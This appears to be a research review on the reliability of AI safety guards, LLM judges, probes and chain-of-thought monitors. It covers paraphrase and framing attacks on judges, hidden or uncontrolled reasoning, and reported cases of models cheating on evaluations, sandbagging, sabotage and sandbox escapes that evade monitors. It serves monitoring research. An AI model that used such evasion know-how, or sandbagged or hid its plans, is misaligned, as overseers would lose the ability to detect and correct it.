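Calibration, the match between a guard's confidence and how often it is right, improved in four guards and worsened in two. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all levels of confidence. For example, if a guard is 90% confident in a group of verdicts and 70% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.20. The error fell from 0.28 to 0.19 in Llama Guard 1B, from 0.26 to 0.18 in the 8B version, and by less in the two ShieldGemma models. It rose from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13 in the two Granite models, which had been the best calibrated.

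Pinneri and Louizos also tested four styles missing from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. After training, the flip rate in the unsafe band fell in every guard, from 48% to 23% on average. In the safe band, it rose in three guards and fell in three. Before training, these styles flipped between 6% and 49% of confidently safe replies, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. *reWordBench* (2025) reports a similar benefit for reward models, which score replies while a language model is being trained. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores also made them more robust to other kinds of changes.

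### When the paraphrases agree on a wrong verdict

A guard model's labels can stay the same when text is reworded and still be wrong. After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest average flip rate across the three bands, 6.5%, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was 49%, about the same as guessing randomly between two labels.

The method can't directly correct the guard when it gets every paraphrase in a group wrong. If five versions of a hateful statement all score about 0.9, the target is also about 0.9 and the loss is close to zero. The result is worse when most, but not all, of the verdicts are wrong, because training removes the correct ones. If the text in the second row of the example table is harmful, the guard classified it correctly in the wordings that scored 0.10 and 0.40, but training pushes both scores towards 0.85.

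*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this error can grow when a language model learns from its own majority answers. Each round of training makes the wrong answer more common, which strengthens its majority in the next round. The share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a chart-reading model on the majority of its own answers and tested it on kinds of charts it had not been trained on. Its answers on those charts became more consistent but less accurate.

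In Pinneri and Louizos's comparison, training towards the mean often produced the fewest flips, but it pushed scores upwards and lowered accuracy. Some guards no longer scored any reply as confidently unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos call such a guard robust only in a trivial sense. Training towards the median also lowered accuracy.

The skew-aware target is meant to keep training from reinforcing wrong verdicts. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a dataset labelled by people, rose after training, which is evidence that the training did not, on balance, do so. In one example, Llama Guard 8B had rated two versions of a sexist claim about women and computer science safe, with scores of 0.94 and 0.90. After training, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40, so learning from some groups of paraphrases can correct an error shared across another group.

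The accuracy gain doesn't show that the guards understand meaning better, though. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain must reflect a change in what the model has learned, because temperature scaling can't change a verdict. But lowering every score's log-odds by the same amount can change verdicts, and it raises accuracy if the guard had been too lenient. Their target favours low scores whenever a group is symmetric or has a few high outliers, so it could have caused such a shift. Comparing AUC, or TPR at a fixed FPR, before and after training would show whether the guards improved or only became stricter.

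In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi found that the choice of threshold can account for much of a guard's apparent performance. The audit tested five classifiers, including versions of Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, on user prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5–92% of harmless paraphrases. Punjabi then used each prompt's paraphrases to set a threshold for that prompt. This cut false alarms to 11–23%, but it also cut detection of harmful prompts from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14% of harmful prompts, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless ones.

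Another remedy is to train with labels. The medical study that distinguished the two flip rates penalized wrong answers as well as inconsistent ones. To train a safety guard this way, people would have to label one version in each group of paraphrases, and that label could then apply to every faithful paraphrase in the group.

### From replies to plans

The same training could work for a monitor that reads written plans, since a developer can reword a finished chain of thought without running the agent again. But a paraphrase must preserve certain details of the plan, such as the order of steps. "Back up the records, then delete them" and "delete the records, then back them up" contain the same actions, but the second destroys the data. A small model that judges similarity loosely might accept the second as a rewording of the first.

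Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used much stricter checks in a test on agents. They reworded the user's instruction but left the agent's thoughts, actions and tool results unchanged. File names, addresses, dates and amounts had to stay identical. Two language models checked each version, and a person read every English one. The 19 guards then judged 1,220 agent steps. The researchers also made a version that differed only in spacing, to measure the noise floor.

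Rewording in English changed few verdicts. Among general-purpose models, the average flip rate was at most 1.4 percentage points above the noise floor. Among four guards built for agents, the largest increase over that floor was 3.5 points. Translating the instruction had a larger effect, adding as much as 10.5 points in one of those guards. In another, translating one request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish raised the share of blocked steps from 12% to 92%.

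These rates are much lower than those in *Guarding the Meaning*, partly because Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted individual verdicts and subtracted the noise floor. The guards may also have relied little on the instruction. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of them, gave identical verdicts on the original steps when the researchers removed the instruction. If a guard relies only on the agent's thoughts and actions, rewording the instruction won't change its verdicts, but rewording the thoughts still could.

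A stability test therefore needs a second test in which the meaning changes. *MetaAct* (2026) includes one for guards written as program code that block an agent's actions. Rewording the agent's goal in four ways changed none of the blocking decisions, while changing its meaning added 22 blocks across 715 actions. Some of the guards never read the goal, so rewording it could not have affected them.

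The monitor in *OwlSight* (2026) is closer to one that reads plans, because it reads a chain of thought together with a description of what to look for. On 266 reasoning examples, it scored the correct description above an alternative 94% of the time. Slightly rewording the description while keeping the chain of thought the same didn't change this figure. None of these tests reworded the agent's plan, so they don't show how many harmful plans a monitor would stop catching if the agent worded them differently.

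## Safety judges: added commentary and repeated runs

A safety judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output as safe or unsafe. Researchers use judges to score safety tests, and a judge that reads an agent's reasoning or actions can serve as a monitor.

### Judging the same text twice

A judge's verdicts can vary from run to run even when the input is unchanged, and the rate at which they flip is called its noise floor. Suppose a judge labels a reply unsafe with probability *q* in each run. Two runs then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 18% if *q* is 0.9. Averaging this probability over all the replies in a test gives the noise floor. Some researchers instead run the judge three times and count the replies whose three verdicts aren't all the same. This happens with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*), or 27% in this example, so this version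 of the noise floor is one and a half times as high.

Now suppose someone alters the reply, and the judge labels the new version unsafe with probability *r*. The two verdicts differ with probability

*q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*)

If the alteration has no effect, *r* equals *q* and the flip rate is again 2*q*(1 − *q*), the judge's noise floor. Only a flip rate above that floor is evidence of an effect.

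The correction can reverse a ranking of judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a safety policy and records of agents' actions. They reworded the policy without changing the records, and had three people confirm that the policy's meaning was the same. They also tested a more lenient policy, which should change some verdicts.

| Judge | Noise floor | Flips above the floor, policy reworded | All flips, policy made lenient |
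|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rewording the policy changed about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 4% of Claude Haiku's. But most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips also occur without any rewording, and the remaining 1.1% could be chance. In the same judge, the lenient policy flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any single rewording did, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

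A perturbation can be harmful even when its flip rate is at the noise floor. If *q* is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever *r* is, so a perturbation could make the judge call such a reply safe every time without changing the flip rate. Researchers also need to check whether the verdicts move mostly in one direction.

The noise floor depends on the cases as well as the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judges pick the better of two answers ten times, with the temperature (the setting that controls random word choice) at zero. In a pilot test with 50 pairs of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 pairs. For the other ten pairs, two runs on the same pair disagreed about a third of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9% when it compared answers from two related Gemini models, but 0.13% in a larger test that compared various models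 with an old version of GPT-4. The answer format also differed between the two tests. A noise floor measured on easy cases may therefore be too low for hard ones.

These judges compared the quality of answers, so their rates don't carry over to safety verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed on a rerun, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The paper includes the same caution about this finding. An overall score that steady is enough for comparing two models, but a monitor acts on each verdict separately, so the individual changes matter.

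### Rounding differences and probe verdicts

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation, because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a graphics processor gets identical results when it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data. The company attributes most of the variation between runs to changes in server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. A model's hidden states for one request can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same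 time.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether such differences change a probe's verdicts. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats (one 32-bit and two 16-bit). The 768 probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, so none monitored safety or plans. Each probe read the hidden state either at the end of the message or at a token the model generated afterwards.

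| Readout position | Verdicts changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the message | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the message, about one verdict in 1,300 changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. In bfloat16, the less precise of the 16-bit formats, a different batch size moved Llama's hidden state by about 1% of its length, compared with about 8% for a typing error ten tokens earlier. Because the ranking of the scores hardly changed, Khatri infers that the verdicts that changed had scores close enough to the threshold for rounding to move them across it, but didn't measure how close each one was.

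The rates are higher at later tokens mainly because the generated text differs between runs. When two candidates for the next token are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and all the text after it may differ. With bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. Across all configurations, the generated text differed in about a fifth of cases, and those cases accounted for about 96% of the changed verdicts at the 20th token.

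In this study, the correct label depended only on the original message, so when two runs gave different verdicts, one of them was wrong. When a monitor reads an agent's plans, two different verdicts could both be right because the plan may have changed between runs. To measure how much the monitor's verdicts vary on identical input, a developer has to save the agent's plan and rerun the monitor on it.

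At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy shifted by only 0.31 percentage points because the changes went in both directions about equally. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate never moved by more than 0.34 points. Safety probes may be less stable because they often face harder cases closer to the threshold and because commercial servers may use much larger batches.

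One configuration failed completely because Gemma's hidden states exceeded the range of the more precise 16-bit format and became invalid values, which Khatri excluded from the results. A deployed monitor would need to detect such values, because a probe can't score them.

Developers can avoid the variation from batching by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes verdicts repeatable, whether or not they are correct. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that such software slows a model by about 34% on average.

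### Commentary around an unchanged reply

A reply's style can also affect how judges rate it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that judges mistook more unsafe replies for safe ones after a language model rewrote them in a storytelling style. But rewriting can also change a reply's content. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed passage before or after it.

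The tests used 300 harmful chatbot replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on language models. The judges received the user's request and the reply, but no agent plans. Five of the nine additions changed only the tone, for example with a disclaimer or a moral reflection. The other four contained a claim, for example that the reply was course material or that the model was refusing.

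For each judge, Zhou and colleagues took the replies it had originally scored correctly and calculated the share it got wrong after the addition. The table shows the highest share for each type of addition. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are guard models, and the keyword rule is a simple program that looks for phrases typical of refusals.

| Judge | Noise floor | Highest flip rate, tone only | Highest flip rate, added claim |
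|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter rubric | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Keyword rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The flip rate averaged 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges across the five tone-only additions. Added claims had much larger effects on the two weaker judges. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to an apparent refusal placed before the harmful text, and Llama Guard 4 to the course framing, which flipped between 10% and 15% of its verdicts depending on which model had written the reply.

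The keyword rule wrongly flagged all 287 refusals it had previously scored correctly when a sentence claiming to provide the information was added at the start. Adding an apparent refusal before harmful replies changed none of its verdicts. The rule presumably checks only the start of a reply, so the second change should also have caused errors. The published description of the rule doesn't explain why it didn't.

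Two annotators checked 145 cases and found the content unchanged in all of them. They confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors by the judge. The other ten replies were labeled "refusal" but contained harmful material. One annotator was an author of the paper, and the other saw only 40 of the cases.

### Whether the flips persist and which way they go

A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges comparing answers needed 11 runs on average for the majority to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95% probability. Voting improves accuracy only when the judge is right in more than half of its runs. If a judge is right in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 3 runs is right 78% of the time, and one over 11 runs is right 92% of the time. If the judge is right in only 30% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs is right 8% of the time.

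Zhou and colleagues ran the judges three times on some of the altered replies. With the apparent refusal, GPT-4o-mini's three verdicts disagreed for 10% of replies, compared with 0.5% for unaltered ones. But taking the majority verdict lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4's errors were even more consistent. The course framing flipped 12.3% of its verdicts in a single run and 11.9% in all three.

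DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor was higher than any of its flip rates, so the researchers draw no conclusion about how the additions affected it. They used the three-run definition of the noise floor. The equivalent for two runs is about 3.2%, slightly below the model's highest flip rate of 3.5%.

The direction of the flips is a second test. When a judge rereads an identical reply, a change from unsafe to safe is as likely as the reverse, so a perturbation with no effect should produce roughly equal numbers of each. With the apparent refusal, 58 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful replies changed from unsafe to safe and 2 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 100 trillion tests. For Llama Guard 4 with the course framing, the counts were 34 and 1.

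The evidence for an effect from tone alone is weaker. The moral reflection, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, changed 14 verdicts to safe and 5 to unsafe. Because the researchers tested nine additions, that difference could be due to chance. For the two weaker judges, the average flip rates from tone-only additions are four to five times their noise floors, but Llama Guard 4's floor was measured on altered replies because the researchers couldn't repeat its runs on the originals.

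Some additions made judges stricter. A disclaimer led Claude Haiku to flag 10 harmful replies it had missed, without missing any it had flagged. A moralising ending had the same effect on Llama Guard 4, with 16 replies newly flagged. The flip rates in the table exclude these changes because they count only changes to verdicts that were correct at first.

### The same model with a stricter rubric

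Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two grading rubrics. The first already included an instruction to judge content instead of tone and a warning that a reply can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. The second was shorter and included an instruction to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. The flip rate for the apparent refusal was 19.9% with the first rubric and 1.7% with the second. The rubrics differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which instruction lowered the rate.

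The published rates suggest that the stricter rubric didn't get this result by flagging more replies of every kind, since GPT-4o-mini flagged roughly one in eight of the unaltered refusals under both rubrics. Some of these refusals contained harmful material, so not all of the flags were false alarms. The study included no ordinary helpful answers, so it doesn't show how often each rubric would flag them.

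### Testing the judge in use

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced in July 2024 as small and low-cost. Zhou and colleagues tested no frontier model as a judge. A newer judge may not share GPT-4o-mini's weakness, but a developer can't assume so, since the highest flip rates differ by a factor of ten even between two specialised guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

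A judge's results under one safety policy may not hold under another. In Weng and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges, but it had the most under a second policy. Developers therefore have to test a judge with the rubric and policy it will use.

The type of content matters too. GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict on all 17 malware replies when the apparent refusal was added, and Llama Guard 4 kept its verdict on all 15 with the course framing, though these are small samples. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are more reliable on code than on prose. Much of an agent's plan is prose, and the agent may write on its own that a task is authorised or that it has considered the risks. To test how a judge handles such remarks, a developer could add them to saved plans that the judge flags and count how many it then lets through over several runs.

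## When the written reasoning itself stops showing the plan

Majority votes, stricter rubrics and noise-augmented training can help only if the text a monitor reads contains some evidence of the agent's plan. Suppose the bill-paying assistant decides to follow the planted instruction and send money to a stranger, but writes only "Paying the bill now". A monitor can read that line correctly and still have no reason to raise an alarm. Improving the monitor will not fix this if it still reads only the written reasoning.

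Researchers track two abilities that make a model more likely to leave its plan out of its written reasoning. The first is solving hard problems without writing out the steps, which gives the model less need to write its plan down. The second is chain-of-thought controllability, the ability to alter its written reasoning on instruction while still doing the task, which could let the model omit the plan on purpose. Both abilities rose sharply in 2026.

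### Hard problems without written working

AISI measures how well a model can solve competition mathematics problems without writing any steps. Each problem has an estimated time that a strong student would need to solve it. The model's time horizon is the estimated time at which it gets half the problems right.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a much longer horizon than earlier models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper by Taylor and colleagues, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models AISI had tested before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's pre-release estimates of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

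These estimates are rough. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. An outside analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Its benchmark has too few long problems to give a more precise figure. Even 8 minutes would be about twice AISI's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures come from different tests.

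Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. This still holds for Astra, but fewer tasks are now hard enough. Deciding to break a rule may also take far less reasoning than solving a competition problem. In July 2026, AISI published tests in which five leading models each did 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online, and some wrote almost no reasoning about the step that AISI flagged. AISI doesn't believe the models were trying to deceive anyone. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

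### Altering the reasoning on instruction

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities published a test of controllability called CoT-Control. It pairs a question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Hiding a plan would take a similar skill, though the test doesn't measure whether a model does this.

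The first scores for how well models control their written reasoning were low. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the same minimum but a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither article explains the difference. The models were much better at controlling their final answers, with scores of 37.8% to 69.3%. GPT-5.2 once noted that it had used a word it was supposed to avoid, then used it four more times.

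OpenAI's newer models do much better. The table shows results from the Astra system card, including AISI's own tests.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI's test | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written working | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's figures cover question-answering tasks with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning. Scores differ greatly between the two controllability tests, but Astra scored about 45 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

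OpenAI compares models at equal length because longer reasoning is harder to control. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking the instruction in each sentence, independently of the others, it would follow it for 50 sentences about 61% of the time, but for 500 sentences less than 1% of the time. 凤凰网 reports that recent models still struggle to follow such an instruction over tens of thousands of words. Similarly, when OpenAI told Astra to carry out a forbidden side task without being noticed, Astra was more likely to mention the task somewhere if it reasoned for longer.

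These tests all gave the model an explicit instruction. AISI's report has no figures on how often models reshape their reasoning in ordinary use.

### What drives both properties

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 10, 2026) traces the two properties to different parts of a model's development. Models do better without writing out their reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reducing perplexity is essentially the goal of a base model's training, so developers can't avoid lowering it without making a weaker model.

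Some architectural changes also improve performance without written reasoning. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before they write each token, so they can do more of the work without writing it down.

Controllability can rise with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and with training on text that other models wrote. The first finding seems to conflict with the March study, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered controllability by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, so a developer can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

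OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. It also calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

In a more direct test, a monitor reads a record of what a model did and answers a question whose correct answer is known, such as whether the model cheated. OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches (its true-positive rate) by the share of negative cases it clears (its true-negative rate). A monitor that catches 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

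When the monitor read only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, so the evidence was missing. When both models wrote longer reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two tests. In one of these, a set of health questions, Astra changed its answers when the experimenters altered some information, but gave other grounds for them in its reasoning. Astra's wording could also be vaguer. In a programming task, it often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, since nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

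### Invalid reasoning behind correct answers

Written reasoning can also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer even when the model has no reason to conceal anything. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial arithmetic problems whose every step a program can check. They trained small language models (124 million parameters) on problems of up to 15 operations. The main model learned only from valid reasoning.

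On problems of familiar length, nearly every correct answer had valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly. But 31.6% of those correct answers, or about 18% of all problems at that level, had invalid reasoning.

More than half of the invalid chains had no errors of form or arithmetic, but failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's examples, the number of organs in a manatee is the sum of the counts of two kinds of organ. One of those counts is 21, which is also the number of manatees in the marsh. A model that adds the number of manatees instead of that organ count still gets the right total, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

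Some of the correct answers were probably lucky. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The reasoning was invalid on roughly 60% of the hardest problems. If 15% of those answers were correct by chance, that would account for about 9 of the 18 percentage points. The remaining 9 points would still be too many errors for a monitor that treats a correct answer as a sign of sound reasoning.

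Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad reasoning. One model was trained on problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, mainly the short ones, although its written steps never concerned the right problem. Another was trained on lightly scrambled reasoning and got 60% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on valid reasoning, although none of its chains passed the check. Written reasoning can therefore help a model reach an answer even when the steps don't validly lead to it. The researchers didn't measure what the models computed internally, and frontier models may behave differently from these small ones.

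Larger models also leave out things that influenced them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. In every test case, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought, so the reasoning couldn't simply be a justification for an answer it already had.

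To find out whether a detail mattered, they removed it and compared the results. If *p*₁ is the share of runs that give the answer when the detail is present and *p*₀ the share when it is absent, then the detail influenced at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the runs that gave the answer. With 50% and 40%, this is 20%. In a difficult task of diagnosing thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and another clinical detail at least 24%. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

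Bürger and colleagues explain how written reasoning can omit what a monitor is looking for, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. A model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but take the patient's sex into account in a single step that leaves no text. For monitoring to work, the specific part of the task being monitored has to require written reasoning, not just the task as a whole. They expect monitoring to become reliable when that part takes many consecutive steps, but haven't tested this.

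One of OpenAI's tests fits their expectation. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming task, and each problem took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions detected this extra work every time. This is good evidence about plans that need long calculations, but much weaker evidence about the bill-paying assistant, whose harmful decision could be as simple as changing one account number.

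### Reasoning, actions or hidden states

The best argument for relying on actions is that an agent usually has to act to cause harm, whatever it writes. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, the company instructed Astra to complete a forbidden side task, such as disabling a monitoring system, without being caught. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also read its actions did far better, and one set to flag anything suspicious missed almost nothing, though that setting produces more false alarms. OpenAI's production system, which ranks alarms by urgency, sometimes ranked the sabotage too low to alert the security team.

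Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. In an AISI experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

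Some harmful plans produce no suspicious action. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging. Each wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, so the reasoning may be the only evidence. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on such a test and avoid detection, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

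A drop that large changes how much one can conclude when the monitor doesn't flag a run. Suppose 1% of runs are harmful and the monitor flags 1% of harmless runs.

| Share of harmful runs caught | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 11% | 10% | 0.9% |

With the weaker monitor, a run that raises no alarm is almost as likely to be harmful as an unchecked run. A run that does raise one is still ten times as likely to be harmful as an unchecked run. Incriminating reasoning is therefore still worth acting on, even when its absence is only weak evidence that a run is safe.

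It is less clear how often a model would hide its reasoning without being told to. OpenAI also ran tests where it mentioned the monitoring but didn't ask Astra to evade it. In the sandbagging test, this barely changed the share of cases the monitor caught. In another test, where OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, the monitor that read only reasoning caught substantially fewer attacks, but a monitor with access to everything still caught them all.

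Hidden states are an attractive alternative because a model that plans without writing must still compute the plan somewhere. OpenAI lists monitoring a model's internal activity among the methods that could supplement reading its reasoning. But the probes tested on typing errors were unreliable on unfamiliar data, and they read users' requests rather than plans. To train a probe for unwritten plans, a developer would also need examples labeled with what the model was planning, and these are hardest to label when the model writes nothing.

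Reading reasoning and actions together is therefore the better choice at present, with probes as an additional check. OpenAI's newest results also support this. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the company's system card from November 2026, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. But monitors that read both the newer model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

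Developers shouldn't take a combined monitor's test score at face value, though. In *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, Faisal (2026) describes an AISI paper, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, in which one monitor's measured miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% when the researchers optimised the test attacks.

### Changing the agent instead of the monitor

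If the written reasoning lacks the plan, a developer can try to make the agent write more of it down, for example by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI found in December 2025 that this can match a larger model that reasons only briefly, while making the agent easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needs more computation to do the same work on every task.

Another option is to train the agent to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought *C* carries information about its own output *Y*. The measure is mutual information:

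*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is what remains afterwards. The difference is the information the reasoning carries about the output, which is zero if the chain of thought is empty. If a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning then lets a reader predict the outcome with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits.

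The method uses no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. A model trained to avoid a monitor's alarms may learn to remove the evidence of a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one trained this way. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not become less informative, both chain-of-thought monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses. Developers may therefore not have to choose between readable text and informative hidden states.

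However, reasoning can earn the reward by predicting what a model will do without giving the real cause. In the thyroid task, a chain of thought that led clearly to the correct diagnosis would carry a lot of information about the output even if it never mentioned the patient's sex. A monitor reading such reasoning might predict a harmful action but miss the planted instruction that caused it.

The monitor also has to receive the text. AISI could usually see only summaries of Astra's reasoning through OpenAI's public interface, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Where AISI could examine the raw reasoning, it found a compressed style with more unclear phrases than in earlier models, though most of the text was still understandable. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.
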